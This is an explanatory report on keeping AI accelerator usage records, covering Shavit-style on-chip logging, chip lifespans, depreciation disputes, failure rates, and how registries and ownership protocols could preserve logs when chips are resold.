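# Keeping AI chip usage records across the service life and resale of the hardware

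## What AI chip usage records are and where they are kept

An AI chip usage record contains the number of hours a chip was active, the number of operations it performed, or a fingerprint of the model it was helping to train. The chips are accelerators, which are data-center processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Most proposals for keeping these records don't cover consumer graphics cards. The first detailed proposal came in 2023, in work on how governments could enforce rules on training very large AI models. No law in force appears to require such records for individual chips.

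Hardware is the starting point because it is hard to copy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators running together for weeks or months, and that only a few companies make them, whereas data and algorithms spread easily around the world. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) observes that a model for social benefit and a model for crime need the same machines and differ at most in code and data. An inspector who counts the chips in a building can therefore learn how much training could have happened there, but not what the chips were used for.

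Some rules already depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A 2023 US executive order required reports on large training runs until the next administration revoked it in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 mechanisms, found that the EU, the United States and Britain had all relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical means of checking them.

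Much of the literature is written with agreements between rival states in mind, and self-reporting is a weak basis for those. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that the uses an owner declared were as declared and confirming that there were no others. A usage record helps with both, because an inspector can compare it with the declaration, and months of unexplained activity on a chip suggest an undeclared use.

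### Use, location and the files behind a record

Most of the political argument in 2026 concerns a different kind of record, the ownership record, which shows who owns a given chip and where it is. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would address this with inspections, company attestations or location signals from the chips. It was still a bill in mid-November, when Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it as one of three chip-security measures under consideration for the annual defense act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes committee text about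 whether an exported chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Nvidia also plans its own location checks at cloud firms outside the United States, with no start date yet, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

None of this touches use. A chip can sit at the right address, in the right company's hands, and train a forbidden model.

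A usage record is usually small, such as a count of hours or a short string of characters. It also needs supporting files to give it meaning: the saved model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the training data and the settings. These files are far larger, and they are also the trade secrets that an AI company least wants to hand over. Shavit's proposed design is largely an attempt to let inspectors check the record without ever holding the supporting files.

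### Shavit's logging design

A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split its weights into shards and place one on each chip. Every training step updates the shards, so each chip in the run holds a current part of the model. Shavit proposes saving each chip's shard occasionally.

At random moments, the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls the device, briefly freezes the chip and copies the shard out of its memory. The moments have to be random because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in fake weights just before each copy. The copy goes through the host computer into long-term storage that the owner controls. The firmware then computes a hash of the shard.

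A hash is a short string of digits that a public formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one digit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash or find a second file with the same hash. An inspector who holds the hash of a shard therefore learns nothing about the model, but can later ask the owner for the shard and quickly check whether it is the right one.

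Shavit describes two places to store the hash. It can stay on the chip, in memory that survives a loss of power and that only the firmware can write to. This option suits data centers with no outside connection. Alternatively, the chip can sign the hash, send it to a server that the inspectors trust, and wait for an acknowledgement before resuming work.

Signing requires a device identity key, a secret key inside the chip. In the usual arrangement, as O'Gara and colleagues describe it, the chip generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one, and shares the public one before any measurements begin. It signs each measurement with the private key, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the measurement came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

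A chip's signature is reliable only if its private key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting that key the main security issue for remote location checks, because a thief who extracts it can fake the chip's location. The same thief could fake the chip's usage log. A more important limit for resale is that a signature identifies the chip, not its owner. Even if the log shows that a chip held a particular shard in April 2027, someone has to know who owned the chip then to establish which company trained the model.

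A lone shard proves little even so, since the inspector knows neither the rest of the model nor how the owner arrived at it. Shavit therefore has the owner keep a training transcript for each run: the settings, including the random seed, the training data in order, and a series of checkpoints of the full model. Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. Instead the inspectors pick pairs of neighboring checkpoints, rerun the stretch of training between them, and test whether the result lands close enough:

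‖W<sub>i+k</sub> − W′<sub>i+k</sub>‖ < ε

Here W<sub>i+k</sub> is the checkpoint the owner saved, W′<sub>i+k</sub> is the one the inspectors got by rerunning k steps from checkpoint W<sub>i</sub>, and ε is a small tolerance, needed because hardware noise makes even faithful reruns give different results. The owner at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The comparison runs on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

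This is the least finished part of the design. It builds on Proof-of-Learning, which other researchers have since found ways to fool, and Shavit left a reliable version as an open problem. Owners must also keep transcripts for small runs as well as large ones, because without the transcript nobody can tell which kind of run a shard came from.

The last component is a directory that links each chip's identifier to its owner. Inspectors draw a random sample of chips from it. They read each chip's serial number, collect the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Reading the serial number also confirms that the owner has not secretly resold the chip.

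The number of chips inspectors need to examine depends on the chance that one randomly chosen chip yields evidence. That chance is the share of the owner's chips that took part in the run, multiplied by the chance that a participating chip logged at least one snapshot. If a chip logs f snapshots a day on average, the chance that it logs at least one over t days is 1 − e<sup>−ft</sup>. Shavit's worked examples use f = 0.1, or an average of one snapshot every ten days. If an owner with 100,000 H100s used 314 of them for a year on a run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations, inspectors would have to examine about 771 chips a year for a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

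In a hypothetical fleet, 10,000 accelerators with this firmware enter service in January 2027, and all of them join one 92-day training run from March to May of that year. The owner sells the remaining chips in January 2031, and the last of them goes to scrap in 2036. At Shavit's rate, each chip logs about nine snapshots during the run, and the chance that a given chip logs none is e<sup>−9.2</sup>, or roughly one in 10,000. After the run, the fleet holds about 92,000 hashes, and nearly every chip has evidence of the run.

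Shavit envisioned inspectors reviewing the past few months, with owners storing their transcripts until the inspection. But the sale in 2031 comes almost four years after the run.

### What a sale or a scrapping does to each piece

In this design, the information showing that a particular chip helped train a particular model is kept in several places, under the control of different people. Shavit states that the directory must be kept current when chips are resold or damaged. The other entries in the table are inferences from where each piece of information is kept.

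| Piece | Where it sits | After a sale | After scrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash on the chip (usage record) | The chip's own memory | Goes to the buyer | Gone, unless someone copied it first |
| Hash on a server (usage record) | A server the inspectors trust | Stays where it is | Stays where it is |
| Weight snapshots and training transcript (supporting files) | The owner's storage | Stay with the seller, unless the contract moves them | Survive for as long as someone pays to store them |
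| Private key (device identity key) | Inside the chip | Goes to the buyer | Gone, though the public key still verifies old signatures |
| Directory entry (ownership record) | Whoever runs the directory | Needs the new owner's name | Needs closing |

Hashes that stay on a chip can cause problems when it is resold. In January 2031 the buyer of the example fleet receives about nine hashes per chip from a training run it had no part in, while the files that would explain them are on the seller's disks. Shavit's rules require the current owner to account for every snapshot on a sampled chip, and treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. An innocent buyer could therefore appear responsible for the seller's training run unless the directory lists past owners, with dates, as well as the present one.

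Later designs move the record off the chip. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing monitoring devices on every cable between a data center and the outside world. The devices hash all traffic in and out, and the hashes go to the inspectors. The operator has to store the underlying data for as long as the agreement requires, so a small hash is kept separately from a large supporting file, as in Shavit's scheme. But the record is tied to the data center rather than to any particular chip, so if the operator sells the chips, the hashes and stored traffic don't go with them.

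### What exists today

On-chip metering does not yet exist in a form that an inspector could rely on. Ansari rates both it and Shavit-style proof of training as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. A chip registry, which is mostly an administrative matter, rates as near-term. Ansari also cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Counted from the end of 2026, that puts widespread metering between the middle of 2032 and the end of 2034, by which time the example fleet would already have changed owners.

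The H100 has performance counters for operations, memory traffic and power. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, note that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress these counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log. That person is normally the owner or operator, so a counter reading from a present-day chip is about as reliable as the operator's own account. As an alternative, Monfared and colleagues tried sending the chip computing puzzles and timing the answers, since a chip that is busy with something else responds more slowly. This method can indicate whether a chip is busy now, but not what it did in earlier years.

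Baker and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful about the long run. They describe chips that would sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model, and say developers have already released a limited version as open source. But they doubt that the security features of current and next-generation chips would withstand a determined state, and warn that hardware flaws could mean replacing millions of chips. David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, as recently as December 1, 2026, that the technical tools for verifying a treaty were not ready to deploy.

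Cloud providers already log chip-hours, chip types, network layout, power draw and bandwidth as ordinary business records, because they need this data to bill customers and detect fraud. Ansari rates this layer of records "currently deployable". The records are incomplete, though, because each provider sees only its own customers, and a company that trains on its own chips has no outside provider to log its usage.

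Owners can also subscribe to monitoring from the manufacturer. Nvidia offers a free service called Fleet Intelligence, which uses a program on the host computer to stream data on utilization, memory bandwidth, power, temperature and errors to Nvidia's cloud. The service also uses signed statements. Newer chips sign measurements of their own firmware and configuration, and Nvidia checks these against the expected values. This check can confirm that a chip's configuration is genuine and unmodified, but not what work the chip has done. The monitoring covers the H100's generation, but the signing does not.

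Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose using companies' internal records as a policy tool. Each AI company would keep a database of all the computing it uses, with an entry for every workload. One sample entry records a research job of 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s, along with the user, the model and the data. Such entries contain much more information than a hash, and companies could probably start keeping them soon. But the sample entries give only the type of chip, with no serial number, so they show what the company did and would not let a buyer look up the history of a particular second-hand chip.

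When the example fleet is sold in January 2031, the evidence of the 2027 run may be on the chips, on an inspector's server, on the seller's disks and in a cloud provider's accounts. A custodian must keep the records and produce them on request. This could be the seller, the buyer, the manufacturer or a public registry. The last chip is scrapped five years later, but the model it helped to train may still be in use as a file that anyone can copy. Shavit's design doesn't specify who should hold the records after the sale, or whether they should outlast the chip and for how long.

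## How long an AI chip stays in service

Any rule about keeping usage records has to reckon with how long the chips themselves last. People mean at least five different things by that:

- The accounting life is the number of years over which an owner spreads the chip's cost in its accounts.
- The earning life is the time during which the chip brings in more money than it costs to run.
- The physical life ends when the chip fails for good.
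- The firmware support period ends when the manufacturer stops issuing updates, including security fixes, for the software built into the chip.
- The oversight life is the time during which the chip could still contribute to a training run that a regulator cares about.

For a single chip these can end years apart, and only the first appears in published accounts.

### Depreciation and the dispute over it

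Depreciation spreads the cost of a machine over its expected life, which the company's managers choose. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if it is depreciated over four years, but only $5,000 a year over eight. The longer period raises profits without any change to the chip.

The large buyers depreciate their servers over five to six years. On January 1, 2025, Amazon cut the useful life it assumes for some of its servers and networking equipment from six years to five. Its *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the change to the faster pace of technology, particularly in AI, and put the extra depreciation for the year at $1.4 billion. Amazon also retired some equipment early, which added $920 million of depreciation in the last quarter of 2024, according to the newsletter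 Deep Quarry.

Meta did the opposite in the same month, lengthening the useful life of most servers and network assets to five and a half years after assessing its equipment. According to Hudson Labs, which compiles figures from company filings, the change reduced Meta's 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and raised its net income by $2.59 billion. Microsoft and Alphabet use six years, according to *Hyperscaler AI Capex*, an analysis of the big cloud companies' spending. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that the credit agreements of CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips, also use six years, with equal yearly depreciation and no resale value assumed at the end.

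In November 2025 Michael Burry, the investor who bet against the US housing market before its collapse, accused Microsoft, Meta, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle of understating depreciation by a total of about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. *The Useful Life Question* reports his estimate that this would inflate Oracle's 2028 earnings by 26.9 percent and Meta's by 20.8 percent. Fortune (2026) covered a similar argument by Brightman in April. Brightman pointed out that steel mills and railway tracks depreciated over 40 to 45 years, while companies depreciate AI hardware over five or six years even though it may be worth little after three.

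Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, faults the accounting rules and is not persuaded that the estimates are unreasonable. US rules don't require a company to depreciate the parts of an asset separately, and a revised estimate changes only future charges. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that software can keep even old hardware productive for longer. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, also accepts six years, but objects to equal yearly charges on a machine that earns most of its money early. Rajgopal answers all of them by arguing that the fact that an old chip still works doesn't prove that the accounting is right or that the purchase paid off.

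Most of this concerns profits, which an inspector has little reason to care about. The underlying question of when owners actually stop using the chips does matter for records.

### Retirement, rent and resale

Cloud companies have mostly retired AI chips well after the critics' figure of three years. Google Cloud shut down its last P100 chips on September 21, 2026, nine years after launch by Zeoli's count. Microsoft's Azure retired the V100 in September 2025 at eight years, and both clouds retired the K80 at about seven. The chips had not stopped working in any of these cases. These ages are counted from each model's launch, so a chip bought two years after launch was two years younger when it was retired.

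Owners keep older AI chips in service because the rent still exceeds the cost of running them. Amazon began renting out the A100 in 2020 at $4.10 an hour, and by September 2026 the chip rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli puts the cash cost of running one at about $0.40 an hour, roughly a third of the rent. In August 2026, CoreWeave signed a contract to rent out A100s until 2029.

An AI chip earns more in its early years. Zeoli's example is an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and rented out 70 percent of the time. It nets $32,500 in the first year, $17,800 in the second and $14,700 in the third. If it then earns about $12,000 a year for three more years, the first two years account for half of the six-year total. But rental prices don't fall steadily. One-year contracts for an H100 dropped to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35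 by March 2026. An owner planning a sale in 2031 therefore can't know much about what the chips will earn by then.

Resale prices fall further than rents. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DumpsterCluster*, collected second-hand prices and fitted them to a curve:

P(t) = P<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>−(t/τ)<sup>β</sup></sup>

P<sub>0</sub> is the launch price, t is the number of months since launch, τ sets the time scale, and β sets how the decline changes with age. A β above 1 means the chip loses value faster as it gets older. The fitted β was 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. A V100 that cost $10,000 in May 2018 sold for about $60 in March 2026, and an A100 that cost $12,000 in May 2020 sold for about $1,900. Elsewhere the paper lists a used A100 at $5,800 and a used H100 at $18,500, so quotes for the same chip family vary a lot.

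People will use old chips if they are cheap. Cao and colleagues bought 128 used V100s in 2024, built them into a cluster made entirely of second-hand parts, and ran a 70-billion-parameter language model on it for a year. To guard against failures, they stress-tested the chips beforehand, discarded the weak ones, and included 10 percent more chips than the work required.

The sources disagree about when the first sale usually happens. Cao and colleagues put the typical stay in a data center at around three years, in line with warranty periods. Cape Fear Advisors observes that owners rarely move a rack once it is installed. It also notes that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies forbid them to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business. Zeoli says such loans run for three to five years. The example fleet is sold after four years, the middle of that range.

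### How often chips fail

Early policy work estimated how often AI chips fail using data from a much older machine. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, drew on a study of the Titan supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Titan's GPUs averaged about three years between failures, or a 28 percent chance of failing in any year, which was about five times the rate their specification implied. For the A100, CNAS had only Nvidia's specification, which implied an annual failure rate of 0.92 percent, so it multiplied that figure by five to get about 5 percent.

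Titan's GPUs may have been unusually short-lived. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation that uses the same study, notes that replacements installed in the 18,688-GPU machine in 2017 lasted significantly longer than the units that had failed. Heavy use alone does not easily explain that difference.

Newer data come from Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. In *Story of Two GPUs*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) analyzed its logs for 448 A100s over 895 days and 608 H100s over 146 days, both periods ending in March 2025. The A100s produced 14,821 critical errors, but Cui and colleagues report that staff replaced only four of these GPUs, all because they would not start up, and two H100s, which had memory faults. Zeoli converts these counts into yearly replacement rates of 0.36 percent for the A100 and 0.82 percent for the H100.

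Six replacements are too few to give a precise rate. Two failed H100s in that much running time are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 3 percent a year. Delta's chips also run under gentle conditions. They are liquid-cooled to around 40°C on average and were busy 51 percent of the time (A100) or 41 percent (H100), whereas a company tries to keep its chips busy around the clock during a large training run.

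A higher figure of 9 percent comes from Meta's account of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. Over 54 days, Meta recorded 419 unplanned stoppages. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and GPU memory caused 72. Together, that is about nine a year for every 100 chips. But Meta was counting interrupted jobs, as Zeoli points out, and most memory errors clear up after a restart, so the figure is better treated as an upper limit on early failures than as an estimate. Zeoli also cites 27,756 V100s that Oak Ridge ran for five and a half years at more than 80 percent utilization. Of these, 0.4 percent logged a double-bit memory error. This is better evidence about long, hard use, though it covers only one kind of fault.

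If a fraction r of the working chips fails each year, the example fleet has 10,000 × (1 − r)<sup>t</sup> chips left after t years. The table shows the results if r stays constant and nobody scraps a working chip.

| Yearly failure rate | Basis | Left in January 2031 | Left in January 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36% | A100 replacements on Delta | 9,857 | 9,681 |
| 0.82% | H100 replacements on Delta | 9,676 | 9,286 |
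| 5% | CNAS's guess for the A100 | 8,145 | 6,302 |
| 9% | Meta's interruptions, counted as dead chips | 6,857 | 4,279 |
| 28% | Titan | 2,687 | 520 |

The 5 percent figure looks too high given the Delta evidence, so it is a cautious one for planning. The right-hand column is much less certain than the one before it, because H100s have not been in use long enough for anyone to measure how they fail in their eighth or ninth year.

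Chip failures alone would do little damage to the evidence of the fleet's 2027 training run. At a failure rate of 5 percent a year, 1,855 chips would fail before the sale. If the logs exist only on the chips, about 17,000 of the run's 92,000 hashes would be lost, but the surviving chips would still hold about 75,000. The records are at greater risk from owners scrapping working chips because newer ones are cheaper to run. Judging by the cloud retirements, most chips end their service this way.

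### Chips that outlive their software

A chip may stop receiving updates while it still works. Version 13.0 of CUDA, the software layer through which programs use Nvidia's chips, dropped the V100's generation in August 2025, eight years after launch by Zeoli's count. People were still buying V100s seven months later. CUDA is not firmware, and a V100 can still run older versions of it, but the date when support ended gives some idea of how long a manufacturer keeps working on a generation.

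The firmware matters more for usage records because, in Shavit's design, it takes the snapshots and writes the log. If someone finds a way to forge log entries after the manufacturer stops updating the firmware, every later entry from that model of chip becomes doubtful. Earlier entries become doubtful too if the flaw lets an owner rewrite the chip's memory, though hashes the chip had already sent to an inspector's server would be safe. A law requiring on-chip logging would therefore need to specify how long the manufacturer must keep fixing the firmware, which can't be determined from the chip's accounting life or failure rate.

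### Depreciation as a retention period

A regulator setting a retention period for usage records might use the hardware's accounting life, which companies already publish and auditors review. Epoch AI, a research group, uses cloud companies' depreciation disclosures to estimate how long servers last.

The useful life used for depreciation is a forecast, and the owner can change it. *Hyperscaler Capital Expenditure*, a reference work compiled largely from company filings, mentions useful-life choices that companies reversed within 24 months. If the period for keeping usage records had been tied to depreciation, Amazon's decision in January 2025 would have shortened it by a year for the servers covered, for reasons unrelated to oversight.

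The period would also depend on who owned the chip. This is when a chip from the example fleet would reach a book value of zero under each of the current schedules:

| Schedule | Who uses it | Fully written off |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Amazon, for some equipment | January 2032 |
| 5.5 years | Meta, for most servers | July 2032 |
| 6 years | Microsoft, Alphabet, CoreWeave | January 2033 |

If several companies had pooled their chips for the 2027 run, records of the same run would expire up to a year apart. The resale in 2031 adds to the problem, because the seller takes the chips off its books on the day of the sale, before any of these dates. The buyer records the price it paid and chooses its own depreciation schedule, which would run to January 2035 if it lasted four years. A buyer who pays $60 for a chip may book it as an expense and have no schedule.

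The published figures also don't describe chips in particular. Meta's figure of five and a half years covers most of its servers and network equipment together, and Cooper notes that US rules don't require the company to separate them. Retention periods tied to the physical hardware would avoid some of these problems, but accounting records are the wrong basis for setting them, because a model trained in 2027 will be just as capable when the chips it was trained on reach zero book value.

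### Whether to stop tracking old chips

A regulator could also stop tracking chips once they reached a certain age, say eight years, on the grounds that old chips are a poor way to train a leading model. According to CNAS, the performance per dollar of high-end AI chips doubles roughly every two years, which is a factor of sixteen over eight years, and training on older chips costs more and takes longer. Old chips also use more power for the same work. Cao and colleagues estimate that, on average grid electricity, running a 70-billion-parameter model on second-hand V100s can cause over 40 times the carbon emissions per token of current hardware. Chips also spread among smaller owners as they get cheaper, and CNAS put the cost of one mail-in inspection at about $200, more than three times the price of a used V100.

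However, Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that older chips such as the A100 can still add usefully to a large training run, even though they are slow and expensive. Legal thresholds count total operations, regardless of how fast the chips perform them. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in about a year. Even if the chips in the example fleet were no faster than H100s, the 8,145 that remain in 2031 at a 5 percent failure rate would reach it in about two weeks, and the 2,687 that remain at Titan's failure rate would take about six weeks.

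Exempting old chips would not save much money either. CNAS proposed checking the location of one chip in every 2,000 each year, which at $200 a check comes to ten cents per chip per year on top of the program's fixed costs. Checking usage would cost more, because it requires larger samples and the owner's files. An age limit adopted today would exempt a small share of the world's chips at first and a much larger share once growth in the number of installed chips slowed. Zeoli calculates that when that number grows by 50 percent a year, 61 percent of installed chips are two years old or younger, compared with 33 percent when there is no growth.

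How long a chip matters to a regulator depends on the risk the regulator is worried about. If the concern is only the world's largest training runs, the threshold rises every year, and a chip may fall below it before its first resale. If the concern is any model above a fixed level of capability, old chips may become more useful over time because better software gets more out of them. A chip's age isn't the natural measure in either case. Ten thousand old chips in one building deserve more attention than eight new ones in a university lab, and CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer. A limit based on the total computing power one owner holds would follow the risk more closely.

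Even a sensible cutoff would apply only to a chip's use after that date. The fleet's logs from spring 2027 are evidence about a particular model, and the chips' slowness by 2036 doesn't weaken that evidence.

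## What happens to a chip's log when the chip changes hands

Ownership, possession and use of an AI chip can each pass to a different company. Ownership is legal title, possession is physical control, and use is the power to decide which programs run. An ordinary second-hand sale transfers all three at about the same time, but leases, loans and cloud rental divide them between companies.

Engineers don't always use "owner" to mean the legal owner. IBM's *Ownership and Control of Firmware in Open Compute Project Devices* (2018) defines the owner as whoever controls which firmware a device may run, even if they didn't buy the device and don't have it on site. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Device Onboard* (2026), a standard for putting new devices under their buyer's control, likewise warns that its "owner" may not be the legal one. A log that identifies the holder of a cryptographic key therefore doesn't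 necessarily identify the company that owned the chip.

### When a new ownership period begins

An ownership period is the time a chip spends under one owner, and the usage records from that time belong to that period. No usage-record law is in force to define when a period ends, so in the last column of this table, a new period begins when legal title passes to a different company.

| Event | Ownership | Possession | Use | New ownership period? |
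|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outright sale | Changes | Changes | Changes | Yes |
| Sale of the whole company | Stays with the company | Stays | Stays | No, but the registry needs the new parent |
| End of a lease | Stays with the leasing firm | Returns to it | Changes | No, unless the user buys the chips |
| Lender seizes pledged chips | Depends on the contract | Usually changes | Changes | Yes, once the lender or a buyer takes title |
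| Hosting site holds another firm's servers | Stays | With the host | Stays | No |
| Cloud rental | Stays | Stays | Changes, sometimes hourly | No |
| Warranty swap | Usually changes for both chips | Changes | Changes | Yes, for each chip |

Owners can easily get around the rule by selling a company that holds the chips. A firm could put 10,000 chips into a subsidiary and sell the subsidiary, and the sale would not change the owner listed in the registry. One registry proposal addresses this by requiring owners to declare who ultimately controls them. Under the proposal, an international non-profit called OHGOOD would keep a list of AI chips and their owners, which would be public by default.

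Leases cause a different problem, because the company that owns the chip isn't the one using it. Morales (2026), in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, describes an arrangement in which another company buys the chips and SpaceX makes quarterly payments to use them for five years. If the log listed only owners, any model SpaceX trained on the chips would appear under the other company's name. For both leases and cloud rentals, the log therefore also needs to show who used the chip during each ownership period. Under the OHGOOD proposal, cloud providers would report a rental within about seven days of its start, add the end date once they knew it, and give less detail for low-risk customers.

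Lenders may end up operating chips they do not own. If xAI defaults, its lenders can take over its 200,000-GPU Colossus cluster and rent it out until the loan is repaid, according to McNulty (2026) in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*. Even if this does not transfer title, someone should read the logs on the day of the takeover, because different people will run the chips from then on. A bankrupt borrower has little reason to help, so it would be better for the loan contract to require signed readings at regular intervals. Lenders might want these readings anyway. McNulty argues that a cluster's worth depends on its operating condition, which lenders cannot see, and Reuters' *Nvidia's bet that its chips can finance the AI boom* (2026) reports that banks and investors value the chips lower than Nvidia does.

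A warranty swap involves two chips, each with its own device identity key and log. The replacement can't inherit the failed chip's history, so the registry has to close one entry and open another. If the failed chip won't start up, like the four A100s replaced on Delta, an inspector can't read any hashes held only on it unless the manufacturer can revive it.

### The lawful second-hand market

Used AI chips are now offered in lots as large as the example fleet. In October 2026 a dealer, Core 4 Solutions, listed 300 racks containing 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million, according to *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* (Tom's Hardware). That is about $6,200 per A100, with the racks and 4,200 processors included.

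The sellers are mostly companies replacing older equipment. The dealer ServerPartDeals advertises for retired AI clusters from enterprises, data centers, disposal firms and other resellers, and will take single cards or whole servers. Online marketplaces, such as the one Compute Exchange opened for used H100s and A100s in July 2026, also match buyers with suppliers. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) lists AI startups, cloud providers and enterprises among the buyers, whose requests ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands.

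Prices for used chips change quickly. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the mid-2024 shortage, more than the retail price of a new one. *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, by the disposal firm HOBI, gives a more recent range of $15,000 to $20,000. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* attributes much of the downward pressure on prices to new generations of chips, which arrive every 12 to 18 months.

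A dealer that buys and resells chips has its own ownership period, even if the chips stay in a warehouse the whole time, but a marketplace that only connects buyers with sellers does not.

US export law already covers some of these sales. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the rules apply to re-export from one foreign country to another and to transfers within a single country. In January 2026 a European company paid $1.5 million to settle a case about a transfer of chipmaking equipment, not AI chips, inside China. Morrison Foerster advises sellers to check that a customer has the power, cooling and floor space to run what it is buying.

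These rules can require a license for a sale, which is different from requiring every sale to be reported. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US chip registry, found American precedents for making US organizations report transfers of military technology, but none for transfers between two foreign organizations. It suggested that the US government could threaten to cut noncompliant firms off from American supply chains, but expected allies to object.

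### A handover in six steps

No published procedure covers the whole transfer of a chip and its usage log. The procedure below combines steps from several sources with some inferred steps.

1. The seller takes a final reading while the chips are still installed. Each chip signs its lifetime totals and a hash of its detailed log, together with a fresh random number from the registry, which stops the seller from passing off an old reading as new. Reading out the hashes comes from Shavit's design, and existing ownership protocols use random numbers in this way. Doing it at the time of sale is an inference.
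2. The seller signs a closing statement listing the chips, the readings, the date and the buyer. This is an inference, and it is necessary because a chip's own signature doesn't show who owned it.
3. The firmware seals the seller's entries, so that nobody can add to them or change them, and opens a new period. This is also an inference, though one existing design contains something close to it.
4. The buyer confirms the purchase to the registry. This comes from the OHGOOD proposal.
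5. The buyer installs its own keys on the chip, and the seller's keys stop working. Existing ownership protocols already do this.
6. The registry records the new owner. The OHGOOD proposal suggests a deadline of about seven days after the transfer, and would check companies' identities when they open an account so as not to repeat the check at every sale.

The buyer's confirmation is the minimum because a seller could otherwise report a sale that never happened and keep the chips. A seller can't prove that it no longer has a chip, but a buyer can prove that it has one by having the chip sign something. The OHGOOD proposal recommends getting confirmation from both sides where possible, but doesn't expect resellers to install every chip just to get a signature.

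Two readings of the chips' usage totals could close the gap in the records from the time a dealer holds the chips. The seller takes one before unplugging the chips, and the final buyer takes another after installing them. If the totals match, nobody used the chips in between.

The seal in step 3 could be a hash that links each ownership period to the one before it:

s<sub>n</sub> = H(s<sub>n−1</sub> ‖ n ‖ T<sub>n</sub> ‖ r<sub>n</sub>)

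Here s<sub>n</sub> is the seal on the nth ownership period, H is the hash function, T<sub>n</sub> is the chip's lifetime total at the end of that period, r<sub>n</sub> is a hash of the detailed log, and ‖ means joining the values end to end. Changing anything in an early period changes every later seal, so a registry that kept its own copy of the latest seal could detect the change.

The amount of data is small. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot every ten days, each chip in the example fleet would hold about 146 hashes after four years. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for the whole fleet come to less than 50 megabytes.

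To encourage owners to register, the OHGOOD proposal adds a refundable deposit of perhaps 5 percent of the chip's price. The manufacturer would pay it, and each year the chip's current owner would collect one of five equal installments. Owners would forfeit part of the deposit for any false entries found in random checks. An unclaimed installment would also signal to the registry that the chip might be missing.

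The deposit on a $40,000 chip is $2,000, returned in five yearly payments of $400. If the payments for the example fleet fall each January from 2028, the first owner will have collected four of them by the sale in 2031. The buyer gets one payment of $400 per chip in 2032 and nothing for the remaining years until 2036. The incentive is therefore weakest when the chips are most likely to change hands. Spreading the same deposit over ten years, or holding part of it back until someone proves that the chip has been scrapped, would suit resale better.

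### What existing ownership protocols keep and erase

The technical steps for transferring control of a device are fairly mature. *Ownership Transfer* describes a detailed procedure for OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip that checks a machine's firmware at startup. In its resale example, the seller wipes any secrets and unlocks the chip with a signed command. The buyer sends its public keys to the seller, who signs them. At the next startup, the chip verifies that signature, erases the memory available to owners, generates a new secret for the buyer and stores the buyer's keys. It disables the seller's keys only once the buyer's software has started successfully.

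A more recent OpenTitan draft lets the seller unlock a chip either for anyone or for one named buyer. Unlocking it for a named buyer fits a registry better, because a thief who intercepted the shipment couldn't install their own keys.

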